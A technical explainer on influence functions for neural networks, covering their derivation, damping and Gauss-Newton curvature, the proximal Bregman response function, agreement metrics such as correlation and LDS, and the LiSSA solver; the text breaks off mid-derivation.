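# Agreement between approximations of influence functions in neural networks

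## What an influence function estimates and how agreement is measured

An influence function estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its data points were given slightly less weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and used it to find the observations on which a regression depended most. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks to trace a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it.

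The exact formula is impractical to compute for a network of ordinary size, so people use several approximations. Two of them can rank the same training examples differently for the same prediction. Whether this difference matters depends on what each one approximates.

### From retraining to a formula

The direct way to learn whether a prediction depends on a training example is to delete the example, retrain the model and check whether the prediction changes. This method, called leave-one-out retraining, requires one training run per example. Influence functions instead use a derivative to estimate the effect of the deletion.

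Let $z_1, \dots, z_N$ be the training examples and $L(z, \theta)$ the loss on example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. Write $\bar{L}(\theta)$ for the average of $L$ over the training set, and suppose that training finds the parameters $\theta^\star$ that minimize it. Now take a small weight $\epsilon$ away from one example $z_m$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \bar{L}(\theta) - \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta).$$

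At $\epsilon = 0$ the solution is $\theta^\star$. At $\epsilon = 1/N$ the example has dropped out of the average, and the solution is what leave-one-out retraining would give. In between, the gradient at the minimum is zero:

$$\nabla \bar{L}(\theta(\epsilon)) - \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

The implicit function theorem now does the main work. If the loss is smooth enough and its matrix of second derivatives at $\theta^\star$ is invertible, then $\theta(\epsilon)$ is a differentiable function near $\epsilon = 0$, and we may differentiate the whole equation with respect to $\epsilon$. Setting $\epsilon = 0$ afterwards removes the one awkward term and leaves

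$$H \,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = H^{-1} \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the parameters. It measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters in each direction. If an example's gradient is equally large in two directions, removing the example moves the parameters much further in a direction where the loss is nearly flat than in one where it curves sharply.

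What people want to know about is usually a prediction and not the parameters. Call the test input or model output in question the query, $q$. The chain rule turns the change in parameters into a change in the loss on the query:

$$I(z_m, q) = \nabla L(q, \theta^\star)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

This quantity, the influence score, is positive when removing the example should raise the loss on the query, meaning the example helped. The predicted effect of removing the example entirely is $I(z_m, q)/N$.

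The sign of the formula varies between papers. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) and *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) derive it with the sign given here. Koh and Liang differentiate with respect to added weight and get a minus sign, a difference that *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) notes in a footnote. A correlation of −0.9 between scores from two codebases may therefore be negative only because the codebases use different sign conventions.

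A one-parameter model shows how the derivative can predict the direction of a change correctly but underestimate its size. If we fit a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the best fit is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. Deleting the 10 moves the mean to 2.5, a change of −1.5. The formula gives $(4 - 10)/5 = -1.2$, which is 20% too small in magnitude because the formula extrapolates linearly from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = 1/5$. With a thousand data points, the shortfall would be 0.1%.

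### Why the formula fails in a neural network

The derivation needs a smooth loss with a single minimum, an invertible Hessian there, and training that reaches the minimum. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but neural networks usually don't.

The most obvious obstacle is the size of the Hessian. For a network with a million parameters, it has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up about four terabytes in single precision, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) studies language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

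An influence score requires only the product of the inverse Hessian and one gradient, a vector called the inverse-Hessian-vector product. One can compute this vector once for the query, then take its dot product with the gradient of each training example. The approximations differ mainly in how they obtain the vector. Iterative solvers such as LiSSA compute it over many steps from curvature sampled in small batches, while EK-FAC replaces the Hessian with a structured matrix that is easy to invert. The simplest scores replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, so they ignore curvature and reduce to a dot product of two gradients.

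Even with a large enough computer, the inverse of the Hessian might not exist. A network with more parameters than training examples typically has families of parameter settings that fit the data equally well. The loss is flat along such a family, so the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero and cannot be inverted. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of the Hessian's principal directions. Eigenvalues close to zero are nearly as bad, because inverting an eigenvalue of 0.0001 multiplies that part of the gradient by 10,000, and a little noise in the gradient can then dominate the score. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward in some direction, so the parameters are not at a minimum and the formula no longer describes how a minimum moves.

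Early stopping also violates the derivation's assumption that the gradient of the training loss is zero, so further training would move the parameters even if no example were removed. Bae and colleagues observe that much of the difference between the original network and a retrained one can then come from the longer training rather than from the missing example.

Two fixes are standard. The first is damping, which adds a positive constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it, and so adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. With $\lambda = 0.01$, an eigenvalue of 10 barely changes, while the eigenvalue of 0.0001 becomes 0.0101 and its multiplier falls from 10,000 to about 99. Koh and Liang used this value for a convolutional network whose Hessian was not positive definite. Damping the Hessian works only if $\lambda$ is larger than the absolute value of its most negative eigenvalue;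 with $\lambda = 0.01$, an eigenvalue of −0.01 would become zero. The choice of $\lambda$ can also change the scores. Hong and colleagues avoided damping when comparing curvature matrices because, they argued, it would bias the comparison. They used the second fix, a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only along directions whose eigenvalues exceed $10^{-4}$ in absolute value and drops the rest.

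The other repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. For training example $i$, let $J_i$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters, and let $B_i$ be the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. The full Hessian then splits in two:

$$H = G + R, \qquad G = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^\top B_i\, J_i.$$

$G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that would remain if the network's outputs were linear in the parameters. For the usual losses (squared error, cross-entropy), it has no negative eigenvalues. The remainder $R$ sums the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, each multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, and its eigenvalues can have either sign. $R$ is small when the network fits nearly every training example closely, because the loss derivatives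 are then close to zero, and when the network is so wide that it is almost linear in its parameters.

Most work combines the two repairs; *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton matrix as standard practice. With $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training actually stopped, the working formula is

$$I(z_m, q) = \nabla L(q, \theta^s)^\top (G + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^s),$$

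where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Any positive $\lambda$ now suffices, and the formula has a value whatever state the network is in. But the argument from leave-one-out retraining no longer supports it. Bae and colleagues show that it approximates a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), in which the network loses the example while staying close to its old predictions and parameters.

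### Three kinds of agreement

The word "agreement" is used for comparisons that have little in common, and a low correlation that would be alarming in one can be expected in another.

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, present LiSSA and EK-FAC as two algorithms for computing the same vector, $(G + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1} v$, where $v$ is a gradient. This vector is fully determined by $G$, $\lambda$ and $v$, so if the two outputs differ for the same inputs, at least one is wrong. The difference alone is not enough to tell which, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. Close agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. For example, EK-FAC and its simpler relative K-FAC both ignore the curvature that links one layer to another, so they will tend to make similar errors where that curvature matters.

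Measuring an estimate's accuracy requires comparing it with the quantity it is meant to approximate, which must be obtained separately by retraining or, for the PBRF, by running the modified optimization. The two can differ because the algorithm computed the inverse-Hessian-vector product inaccurately (solver error) or because the influence formula extrapolates linearly (linearization error). Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, warn that an inaccurate product can make influence functions look less reliable than they are.

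Finally, two methods may disagree because they correctly estimate different quantities. Li and colleagues call this specification mismatch. They isolated it using logistic regression on small images of clothing, which left little room for approximation error because there was a single minimum and they could compute the Hessian accurately. They ranked training examples by the effect of one gradient step on each example, and again by the effect of re-optimizing the model with slightly more weight on that example, which the inverse Hessian describes. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. Replacing the loss on the query with the query's logit, the model's raw output before conversion to a probability, also changed the ranking considerably.

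That experiment is relevant to the scores that use no curvature. A dot product of gradients is a first-order estimate of the effect of one gradient step. If it ranks examples differently from an EK-FAC score, it may be a bad estimate of the influence score or a good estimate of something else, and we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

Randomness in training creates another pair of targets. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) separates an example's average effect over freshly initialized networks from its effect on one network with a fixed initialization and data order. A method could estimate one accurately and the other poorly. For this reason, Bae and colleagues use "gap" for a difference between two questions and "error" for a failure to compute the answer to one. More computation can reduce an error but not a gap.

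### Correlation, overlap and scale

Suppose that two methods have scored the same $n$ training examples for one query, with scores $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ whose means are $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the points $(a_i, b_i)$ lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores, so it equals 1 whenever the two methods put the examples in the same order.

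Pearson and Spearman correlations can differ greatly on the same scores. Suppose one method gives five examples the scores (1, 2, 3, 4, 100) and another gives them (4, 3, 2, 1, 100). Both lists have mean 22. The numerator of the Pearson correlation is 7,600, of which the last example contributes $78 \times 78 = 6{,}084$, and the denominator is 7,610, so the correlation is 0.999. The Spearman correlation, computed from the ranks (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (4, 3, 2, 1, 5), is exactly 0. Without the last example, both correlations are −1 because the methods rank the other four examples in opposite orders.

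Influence scores in practice are skewed enough that the choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation matters. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models has a heavy tail, with a few sequences scoring far above the rest. Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with the PBRF for LeNet, a small image classifier, on handwritten digits, and found a Pearson correlation of 0.93 but a Spearman correlation of 0.52.

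Rank correlations can also mislead. Spearman correlation gives every position equal weight, and in a large training set most examples may have scores near zero, whose order is largely noise. Two methods can therefore agree on all the influential examples and still have a low Spearman correlation. Kendall's τ, which Li and colleagues use, has the same property. It is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the five scores above, it is −0.2.

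Someone who wants to know which training examples led to a prediction will read perhaps ten of them. Top-k overlap suits this use because it measures the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring examples that two methods share. In the five-example case the overlap is complete for $k = 1$, one half for $k = 2$ and one third for $k = 3$, so a single value of $k$ can mislead. Two random rankings of a million examples would share on average one hundred-thousandth of their top ten, so even a 20 percent overlap is far above chance. Precision at ten, which Sindlinger and colleagues report, is a different measure. It is the fraction of a method's top ten examples that have a property fixed in advance, such as a certain grammatical construction, so two methods could each score 50 percent without sharing any examples.

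None of these measures depends on scale. Multiplying every score from one method by ten leaves both correlations and the top-k overlap unchanged, even though it makes the predicted changes in loss ten times as large. This matters when the scores are used to estimate how much the loss would change, rather than only to rank the examples for one query. Agreement in scale must therefore be measured separately, for example by the slope of a line fitted through the origin to one set of scores against the other, or by the size of $a - b$ relative to the size of $b$.

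Some methods are designed to discard the scale of influence scores. Sindlinger and colleagues normalize the transformed gradients to unit length, which turns scores into cosine similarities and keeps examples with very large gradients from dominating. This also changes the ranking of training examples, because each example's gradient is divided by its own length. They say this normalization is why the top results for factual queries include many short fragments, such as datelines.

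### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests scores against retrained networks. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *TRAK* because they saw problems with the other tests: inspecting the top examples is subjective, leave-one-out effects take too much computation to measure at scale, and success at a side task such as finding mislabelled data may depend too much on the task. The procedure below uses the query's loss as the output.

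1. Draw random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction of the examples.
2. Train a network on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. Predict each loss from the influence scores by adding up the scores of the examples left out.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between recorded and predicted losses across the subsets, and average it over queries.

Step 3 assumes that influence is additive, as any first-order formula does. This assumption fails when examples can substitute for one another. If the training set contains two copies of the only document that states some fact, removing either copy alone may have little effect, but removing both may have a large effect that the sum of their two small scores misses.

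Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 retrained networks are enough. Random differences between training runs add noise to the recorded losses, which lowers the LDS even for perfect scores. Hong and colleagues therefore averaged over 50 random seeds for each of 100 subsets, each containing half the data. This took 5,000 training runs per setting, for small networks on 8×8-pixel images.

Removing half the training set is also a much larger change than the infinitesimal one in the derivation. A low LDS may come from a bad solver, the extrapolation to a larger change, interactions between examples, or the difference between retraining and the quantity the scores approximate. Comparing two methods' LDS values also doesn't show how closely the methods agree with each other. If each has an LDS of 0.5 on some query, the correlation between their predictions can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.

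## What the estimates approximate: retraining and the proximal Bregman response function

Even a perfectly computed damped Gauss-Newton score usually fails to predict the effect of retraining a neural network without an example. Bae and colleagues explain why by starting from leave-one-out retraining and changing the procedure one step at a time until it matches the score's formula. The first three changes create gaps because they alter the quantity being estimated, and the last two add errors in estimating it.

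### Starting from the trained network

Leave-one-out retraining normally begins from the original random parameters, which is called a cold start. The influence formula extrapolates from the trained parameters, so it is closer to a warm start, in which training continues from those parameters without the example. Both runs end at the same point if the loss has a single minimum, but if it has many, the one gradient descent reaches depends on where it began. The difference between the two end points is called the warm-start gap.

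A linear model with two parameters can produce this gap. Let the prediction be $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$ and the loss be squared error. Example A has input (1, 1) and target 2, and example B has input (1, 0) and target 2. The only parameters that fit both are (2, 0). If B is removed, a warm start stays at (2, 0) because the model already fits A perfectly. A cold start from (0, 0) moves along the direction (1, 1) and stops at (1, 1), where the prediction for B's input is 1 instead of 2. Removing B therefore changes this prediction only under the cold-start measure.

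The influence score agrees with the warm start here. The gradient of B's loss at (2, 0) is zero, so B's score is zero for every query. Any example that a network fits exactly under squared error also has a score of zero, even if the network could predict it correctly only by memorizing it. Under cross-entropy, the gradient of a well-fitted example is small but not zero.

Damping also changes what the estimates approximate, because it is equivalent to adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^\star\rVert^2$ to the objective, which keeps the parameters closer to their starting values. The proximity gap is the difference between warm-start retraining with this penalty and without it. In a direction where the loss has curvature $c$, the penalty shrinks the first-order change in the parameters to a fraction $c/(c+\lambda)$ of its undamped size, so it suppresses movement mostly where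 the curvature is small.

Bae and colleagues compare the penalty to early stopping, which has a similar effect when the loss is quadratic. On this interpretation, the penalized warm start describes how the network would change if it were trained a little longer without the example.

### When training stopped before the minimum

Both steps so far assume that training reached a minimum $\theta^\star$. If training stopped earlier, at $\theta^s$, retraining from a warm start also continues the unfinished training.

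The model in the previous section fits a single number to the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Suppose its training stopped at 3 instead of reaching the mean, 4. Training to convergence without the 10 then moves the number to 2.5, a change of −0.5. Training to convergence on all five points would have moved it up by 1, so the −0.5 combines +1 from additional training with −1.5 from the removal. Bae and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a partly trained classifier. The influence estimate for a point in one corner predicts a change in the decision boundary near that corner, while retraining shifts the boundary everywhere because the classifier keeps learning the other points.

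They treat the additional training as a nuisance and look for an objective that resembles the training loss but already has its minimum at $\theta^s$. Let $f_i(\theta)$ be the network's outputs on training example $i$, and let $\ell_i(y)$ be the loss on that example when the outputs are $y$. For the usual losses $\ell_i$ is a convex function of the outputs, even though the loss is not convex in the parameters. The Bregman divergence that $\ell_i$ generates is

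$$D_i(y, y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s).$$

The Bregman divergence is the height of the loss at $y$ above the plane tangent to the loss surface at $y^s$. A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so the divergence is never negative, and it is zero when $y = y^s$.

The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, gives the parameters that minimize

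$$P(\theta, \epsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f_i(\theta), f_i(\theta^s)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\, L(z_m, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

for each value of $\epsilon$. The first term penalizes changes in the network's predictions on the training set. The second rewards a higher loss on the example $z_m$, which is how the objective expresses the loss of that example. The third is the damping penalty, now centred on $\theta^s$. The difference between this solution and the penalized warm start is the non-convergence gap.

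When $\epsilon = 0$, only the first and third terms remain. Neither can be negative and both are zero at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ minimizes the objective. This holds whether or not training had converged (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The loss needs to be convex only in the outputs, not in the parameters. The minimum is unique because the penalty is positive everywhere except at $\theta^s$.

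One feature of the objective is easy to miss. The removed example still appears in the first sum, where it helps to hold the old predictions in place. At full removal, $\epsilon = 1/N$, its two contributions combine into

$$\frac{1}{N}\big[D_m(y, y^s) - \ell_m(y)\big] = -\frac{1}{N}\big[\ell_m(y^s) + \nabla \ell_m(y^s)^\top (y - y^s)\big],$$

which is linear in the outputs. The example's own curvature has cancelled. What remains is a constant push on the network's output for that example, in the direction that raises its loss fastest, and the other examples and the damping penalty resist it.

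### Training on the network's own predictions

The Bregman term has a simple interpretation for the two most common losses. With squared error, $\ell_i(y) = \frac{1}{2}\lVert y - t_i\rVert^2$, the divergence is $\frac{1}{2}\lVert y - y^s\rVert^2$. This doesn't depend on the target $t_i$, and it is the ordinary training loss with the network's own earlier outputs $y^s$ as the targets.

For cross-entropy, let $y$ be the logits, $p$ the class probabilities that they produce, and $c$ the correct class. The loss is $\log \sum_k e^{y_k} - y_c$. The label enters only through $-y_c$, which is linear in $y$ and therefore cancels against the tangent plane. The remainder is

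$$D_i(y, y^s) = \sum_k p^s_k \log \frac{p^s_k}{p_k},$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones. Apart from a constant, this is the cross-entropy of the new predictions with the old probabilities as soft labels.

Suppose that a photograph is labeled "dog" and the partly trained network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3. Changing both probabilities to 0.5 would lower the original loss from 1.20 to 0.69, so further training would tend to move them in that direction. The same change would raise the Bregman term from zero to 0.08. The Bregman term penalizes departures from the network's current predictions, even when they are wrong. Once $\theta^s$ is fixed, the removed example's label is the only training label that affects the objective.

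Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) rely on this property in *Steering by Influence*, where they use influence scores to choose texts for steering a language model, which means shifting its internal activations towards a concept. Inverse curvature scales down the parameter directions in which a small step would change many existing predictions. A text therefore scores highly if giving it more weight would strengthen the concept while changing little else.

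### Why the Gauss-Newton matrix is exact here

The PBRF still requires an optimization run for each removed example. To derive a formula, we define $\delta = \theta - \theta^s$ and simplify the objective near $\theta^s$. As before, $J_i$ and $B_i$ are the derivative matrices that make up the Gauss-Newton matrix, here evaluated at $\theta^s$.

First, treat the network's outputs as linear in the parameters, so that $y - y^s = J_i \delta$. Second, replace each $\ell_i$ inside the divergence by its second-order expansion around $y^s$:

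$$\ell_i(y^s) + \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y - y^s) + \tfrac{1}{2}(y - y^s)^\top B_i\, (y - y^s).$$

The divergence subtracts the constant and linear parts, which leaves $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top J_i^\top B_i J_i\, \delta$. Averaged over the training set, this is $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top G \delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Third, replace the loss on the removed example by its first-order expansion. Without constants, the objective becomes

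$$\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\, \delta \;-\; \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^s)^\top \delta \;+\; \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

Its gradient is zero when $(G + \lambda \mathbf{I})\,\delta = \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^s)$. Because $\lambda$ is positive, the matrix is invertible and the only solution is

$$\delta = \epsilon\,(G + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^s).$$

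Multiplying by the gradient of the query's loss gives $\epsilon\, I(z_m, q)$, the damped Gauss-Newton influence score times the weight removed. The linearized PBRF and the influence estimate are the same thing. (Bae and colleagues print the second-order expansion without its factor of one half. Taken literally, that would put $2G$ in the result, but the rest of their derivation is consistent with the factor in place.)

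So far this shows that a simplified objective leads to the formula. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, establish something stronger by differentiating the PBRF objective itself, with no simplification. The gradient of the divergence for example $i$ is $J_i(\theta)^\top e_i(\theta)$, where

$$e_i(\theta) = \nabla \ell_i(f_i(\theta)) - \nabla \ell_i(f_i(\theta^s)).$$

Differentiating again gives two terms. The first is $J_i^\top B_i J_i$, and the second is the sum of the second derivatives of the outputs, each multiplied by a component of $e_i$. At $\theta^s$, $e_i$ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the Hessian of the averaged divergence is exactly $G$. By the implicit function theorem, the derivative of the PBRF at $\epsilon = 0$ is then $(G + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\nabla L(z_m, \theta^s)$.

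The corresponding term in the Hessian of the training loss, $H = G + R$, is the remainder $R$, which usually does not vanish. $G$ and $H$ can therefore differ greatly, even in a network with one parameter and output $\theta^2$. Suppose that training stopped at $\theta = 1$, that every target is 3 and that the loss is half the squared error. The first and second derivatives of the output are both 2, so $G = 4$ and $R = (1 - 3) \times 2 = -4$. Then $H = 0$, which has no inverse. The Bregman term is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta^2 - 1)^2$, and its second derivative at $\theta = 1$ is 4, which equals $G$, in line with the general result.

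Whether the Gauss-Newton matrix or the Hessian is more accurate depends on what the estimate is meant to approximate. People usually introduce the Gauss-Newton matrix as a convenient substitute for the Hessian, and it is one when the target is retraining from a true minimum, because the classical derivation calls for the Hessian. When the target is the PBRF, the Gauss-Newton matrix is correct by construction, and an estimate that used the full Hessian would have an error that even an exact solver could not remove.

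The same calculation shows that the name "non-convergence gap" is slightly misleading. In a model that is linear in its parameters, the gap vanishes at convergence, because the averaged divergence is then the training loss minus its minimum value. In a nonlinear network that has converged without fitting every example, the two objectives can still differ in curvature by $R$, which leaves part of the gap.

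The result is local. Choi and colleagues assume that the outputs and losses are twice continuously differentiable near $\theta^s$, so for networks with kinks, such as those built from rectified linear units, the argument applies only in regions without kinks. The result also describes only an infinitesimal change in weight. At full removal, the PBRF objective of a nonlinear network may have several minima, and the proof does not establish which one an optimizer will find.

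### Linearization error and solver error

The table sets out the whole path. Each row changes one thing in the row above it.

| Procedure | Objective | Starting point | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start retraining | $\bar L(\theta) - \epsilon L(z_m, \theta)$ | original random parameters | |
| Warm-start retraining | the same | $\theta^s$ | warm-start gap |
| Penalized warm start | the same, plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2$ | $\theta^s$ | proximity gap |
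| PBRF | $P(\theta, \epsilon)$ | $\theta^s$ | non-convergence gap |
| Linearized PBRF | $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top (G + \lambda\mathbf{I})\delta - \epsilon \nabla L(z_m, \theta^s)^\top\delta$ | $\theta^s$ | linearization error |
| Computed estimate | whatever the algorithm returns | $\theta^s$ | solver error |

Linearization error can arise because the network's outputs are nonlinear in the parameters or because the loss is not quadratic. It can also arise because the formula ignores the curvature of the removed example's own loss. In the model that fits one number, the outputs are linear and the loss is quadratic, so only the ignored curvature causes error. If that model has converged to 4 and $\lambda$ is zero, the PBRF for removing the 10 is −1.5, the same as retraining, while the formula gives −1.2.

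Adding a second 10 to the data raises the mean by 1, while the formula gives +1.2. Grosse and colleagues describe influence in terms of adding a sequence to a language model's training data instead of removing one. To first order, adding and removing have equal and opposite effects, but here adding a second 10 changes the mean by +1 and removing the original changes it by −1.5.

Omitting an example's own curvature rarely matters when the training set is large, but the omissions add up for a large group. Choi and colleagues added the missing curvature back for groups of 1% to 30% of the training data in three models. The corrected estimates predicted the size of the PBRF change better in every case, although simply summing the individual scores already ranked the groups accurately.

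Solver error is the difference between the exact solution of the linear system and the algorithm's output. For an iterative method, it comes mainly from stopping early or sampling too little data. For EK-FAC, it includes error from the structure that the method imposes on the curvature matrix. Solver error can be systematic. Bae and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that stopping LiSSA early acts like additional damping, so its error can resemble a larger proximity gap.

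The distance between retraining and the computed estimate is at most the sum of the five differences, because each difference is one step along a path of intermediate solutions. The distance can be smaller than the sum because the steps can partly cancel. In the neural networks that Bae and colleagues tested, the three gaps made up most of the sum. Increasing the damping strength $\lambda$ makes the linear system easier to solve and keeps the parameters closer to $\theta^s$, which reduces both errors, but it widens the proximity gap.

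### Is the yardstick circular?

Bae and colleagues propose the PBRF as a gold standard for judging influence estimates, but they may have obtained it by changing the target until it matched the method. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) object in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that its objective is "tailored specifically to be closer to influence functions".

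This is a fair description of how the PBRF came about, and the point extends further. If we delete the Bregman term and linearize the remaining loss term, the minimum lies at $\delta = \epsilon \nabla L(z_m, \theta^s)/\lambda$, and a dot product of gradients is exactly right, up to scale. So almost any gradient-based score can have a reference that it matches to first order. Even with the Bregman term in place, the damped score reduces to gradient similarity when $\lambda$ becomes very large, as Dixon and colleagues note. A high correlation with a heavily damped PBRF is therefore easy to achieve and correspondingly uninformative.

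Wei and colleagues prefer further training as a reference. They continue training the final network twice, once on the full dataset and once without the example, and take the difference between the two outputs to correct for the effect of training longer. Averaging this difference over many random orders of the data removes most of the noise. The procedure doesn't use a Bregman divergence, and people who have only the finished network can carry it out.

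The two references differ even in a simple case. When the model that fits one number has stopped at 3, training it to convergence with and without the 10 gives a difference of $2.5 - 4 = -1.5$. The PBRF with no damping gives −1.75. Its Bregman term replaces all five data points with 3s, and the 10 is further from 3 than from the mean, so removing it changes the fit more. Subtracting the effect of extra training from retraining therefore does not give the PBRF.

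The usual influence formula, evaluated at 3, gives −1.4. Wei and colleagues derive a more general version that corrects the example's gradient for the movement that further training would cause. The corrected formula gives −1.2 here, the same value the usual formula would give at the true minimum.

In tests of eight existing methods against further training, influence functions did not perform especially well. The tests used small networks on four tabular datasets, an image classifier and a language model fine-tuned to classify sentiment, with 100 random orderings for each comparison. Dot products of gradients matched the effect of a little further training better than influence functions did, but matched it less well as training continued. LiSSA and conjugate gradient, another iterative solver, kept their level of agreement or improved slightly, but never reached the dot products' best values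 within the amount of further training tested. Agreement was much lower for the image and language models than for the tabular ones.

LiSSA also did consistently worse with the full Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton matrix. This is surprising, because a second-order expansion of further training contains the Hessian. The comparison can't show whether the matrix or the solver caused the worse results. The PBRF removes this kind of ambiguity.

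Bae and colleagues wanted a well-defined quantity for judging algorithmic choices directly. The numbers above show why this is useful. The uncorrected formula's −1.4 is closer to the further-training value of −1.5 than the corrected −1.2 is, but only because two differences largely cancel: the PBRF overshoots further training by 0.25, and the linear formula falls short of the PBRF by 0.35. Comparing the estimates only with further training might therefore lead someone to conclude that the correction makes the estimate worse, and a more accurate extrapolation could make the uncorrected formula look worse. When the estimates are compared with the PBRF, using the same $\lambda$ on both sides, any disagreement comes from linearization or the solver, provided that the optimizer has found the right minimum.

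Influence estimates are not guaranteed to agree with the PBRF. Ordinary gradient-based training can minimize the PBRF's nonlinear objective without inverting any matrix, so a bad linear approximation or an inaccurate solver in the estimate can show up as a discrepancy. The network also needs no special preparation. Earlier studies often added strong regularization or trained to convergence to make retraining a usable reference, and Bae and colleagues object that people don't normally train networks that way. According to Choi and colleagues, later studies have used the PBRF to evaluate inverse-curvature solvers and influence estimates for language models.

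This defence justifies using the PBRF to test algorithms, but it doesn't show that the PBRF is the quantity a user wants. Bae and colleagues argue that many applications, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't depend on the exact result of retraining. Grosse and colleagues are more cautious about language models. They check their estimates against the PBRF but leave open how well it captures the training phenomena they want to understand, and they expect it to miss changes such as the formation of complex circuits or a global reorganization of what the network has learned. If a document helped to trigger such a change early in training, removing it while keeping the parameters near their final values may do almost nothing, because the PBRF's objective penalizes departures from the predictions that the change made possible.

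## When iterative solvers should agree: LiSSA and conjugate gradient

LiSSA and conjugate gradient both solve the linear system $(G + \lambda \mathbf{I})\,u = v$, where $v$ is the query gradient, so they should produce the same influence scores if they run long enough. People usually stop them early to save computation, and the scores can then differ because each solver has found a different part of the solution.

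### The LiSSA recursion

Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan published LiSSA, short for "Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm", in 2017 as a method for training models. Koh and Liang borrowed the part that computes an inverse-Hessian-vector product. From a starting vector $u_0$, it repeats

$$u_t = u_{t-1} - s\,\big[(\tilde G_t + \lambda \mathbf{I})\,u_{t-1} - v\big],$$

where $\tilde G_t$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of a small random batch of training data and $s$ is the step size. At the solution the bracket averages to zero, so $u$ stops moving apart from the noise of sampling.

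The recursion needs only the product of $\tilde G_t$ with a vector, so it never forms the matrix. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, compute this product with three forward passes and one backward pass through the network, so they can run LiSSA on a 7-billion-parameter language model with four GPUs. Each step still takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and accurate results often take thousands of steps, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*.

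LiSSA is stochastic gradient descent on a quadratic function. Let

$$Q(u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,u^\top (G + \lambda \mathbf{I})\,u - u^\top v.$$

The gradient of $Q$ is $(G + \lambda \mathbf{I})u - v$, which is zero only at the vector we want. The bracketed term in the recursion is this gradient with $G$ replaced by its estimate from one batch. Fisher, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* that LiSSA and stochastic gradient descent produce identical sequences if they start from the same vector and draw the same samples. The full LiSSA procedure also averages several independent runs to reduce noise.

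Many papers write the recursion as $r_t = v + (\mathbf{I} - s(\tilde G_t + \lambda \mathbf{I}))\,r_{t-1}$. This version converges to the solution divided by $s$, so its output must be multiplied by $s$. Without this correction, the ranking of training examples stays the same, but every score is too large by a factor of $1/s$, which is 1,000 if $s = 0.001$.

To see what the recursion has computed after $T$ steps, ignore the sampling noise and start from $u_0 = 0$. Unrolling the steps gives a geometric series:

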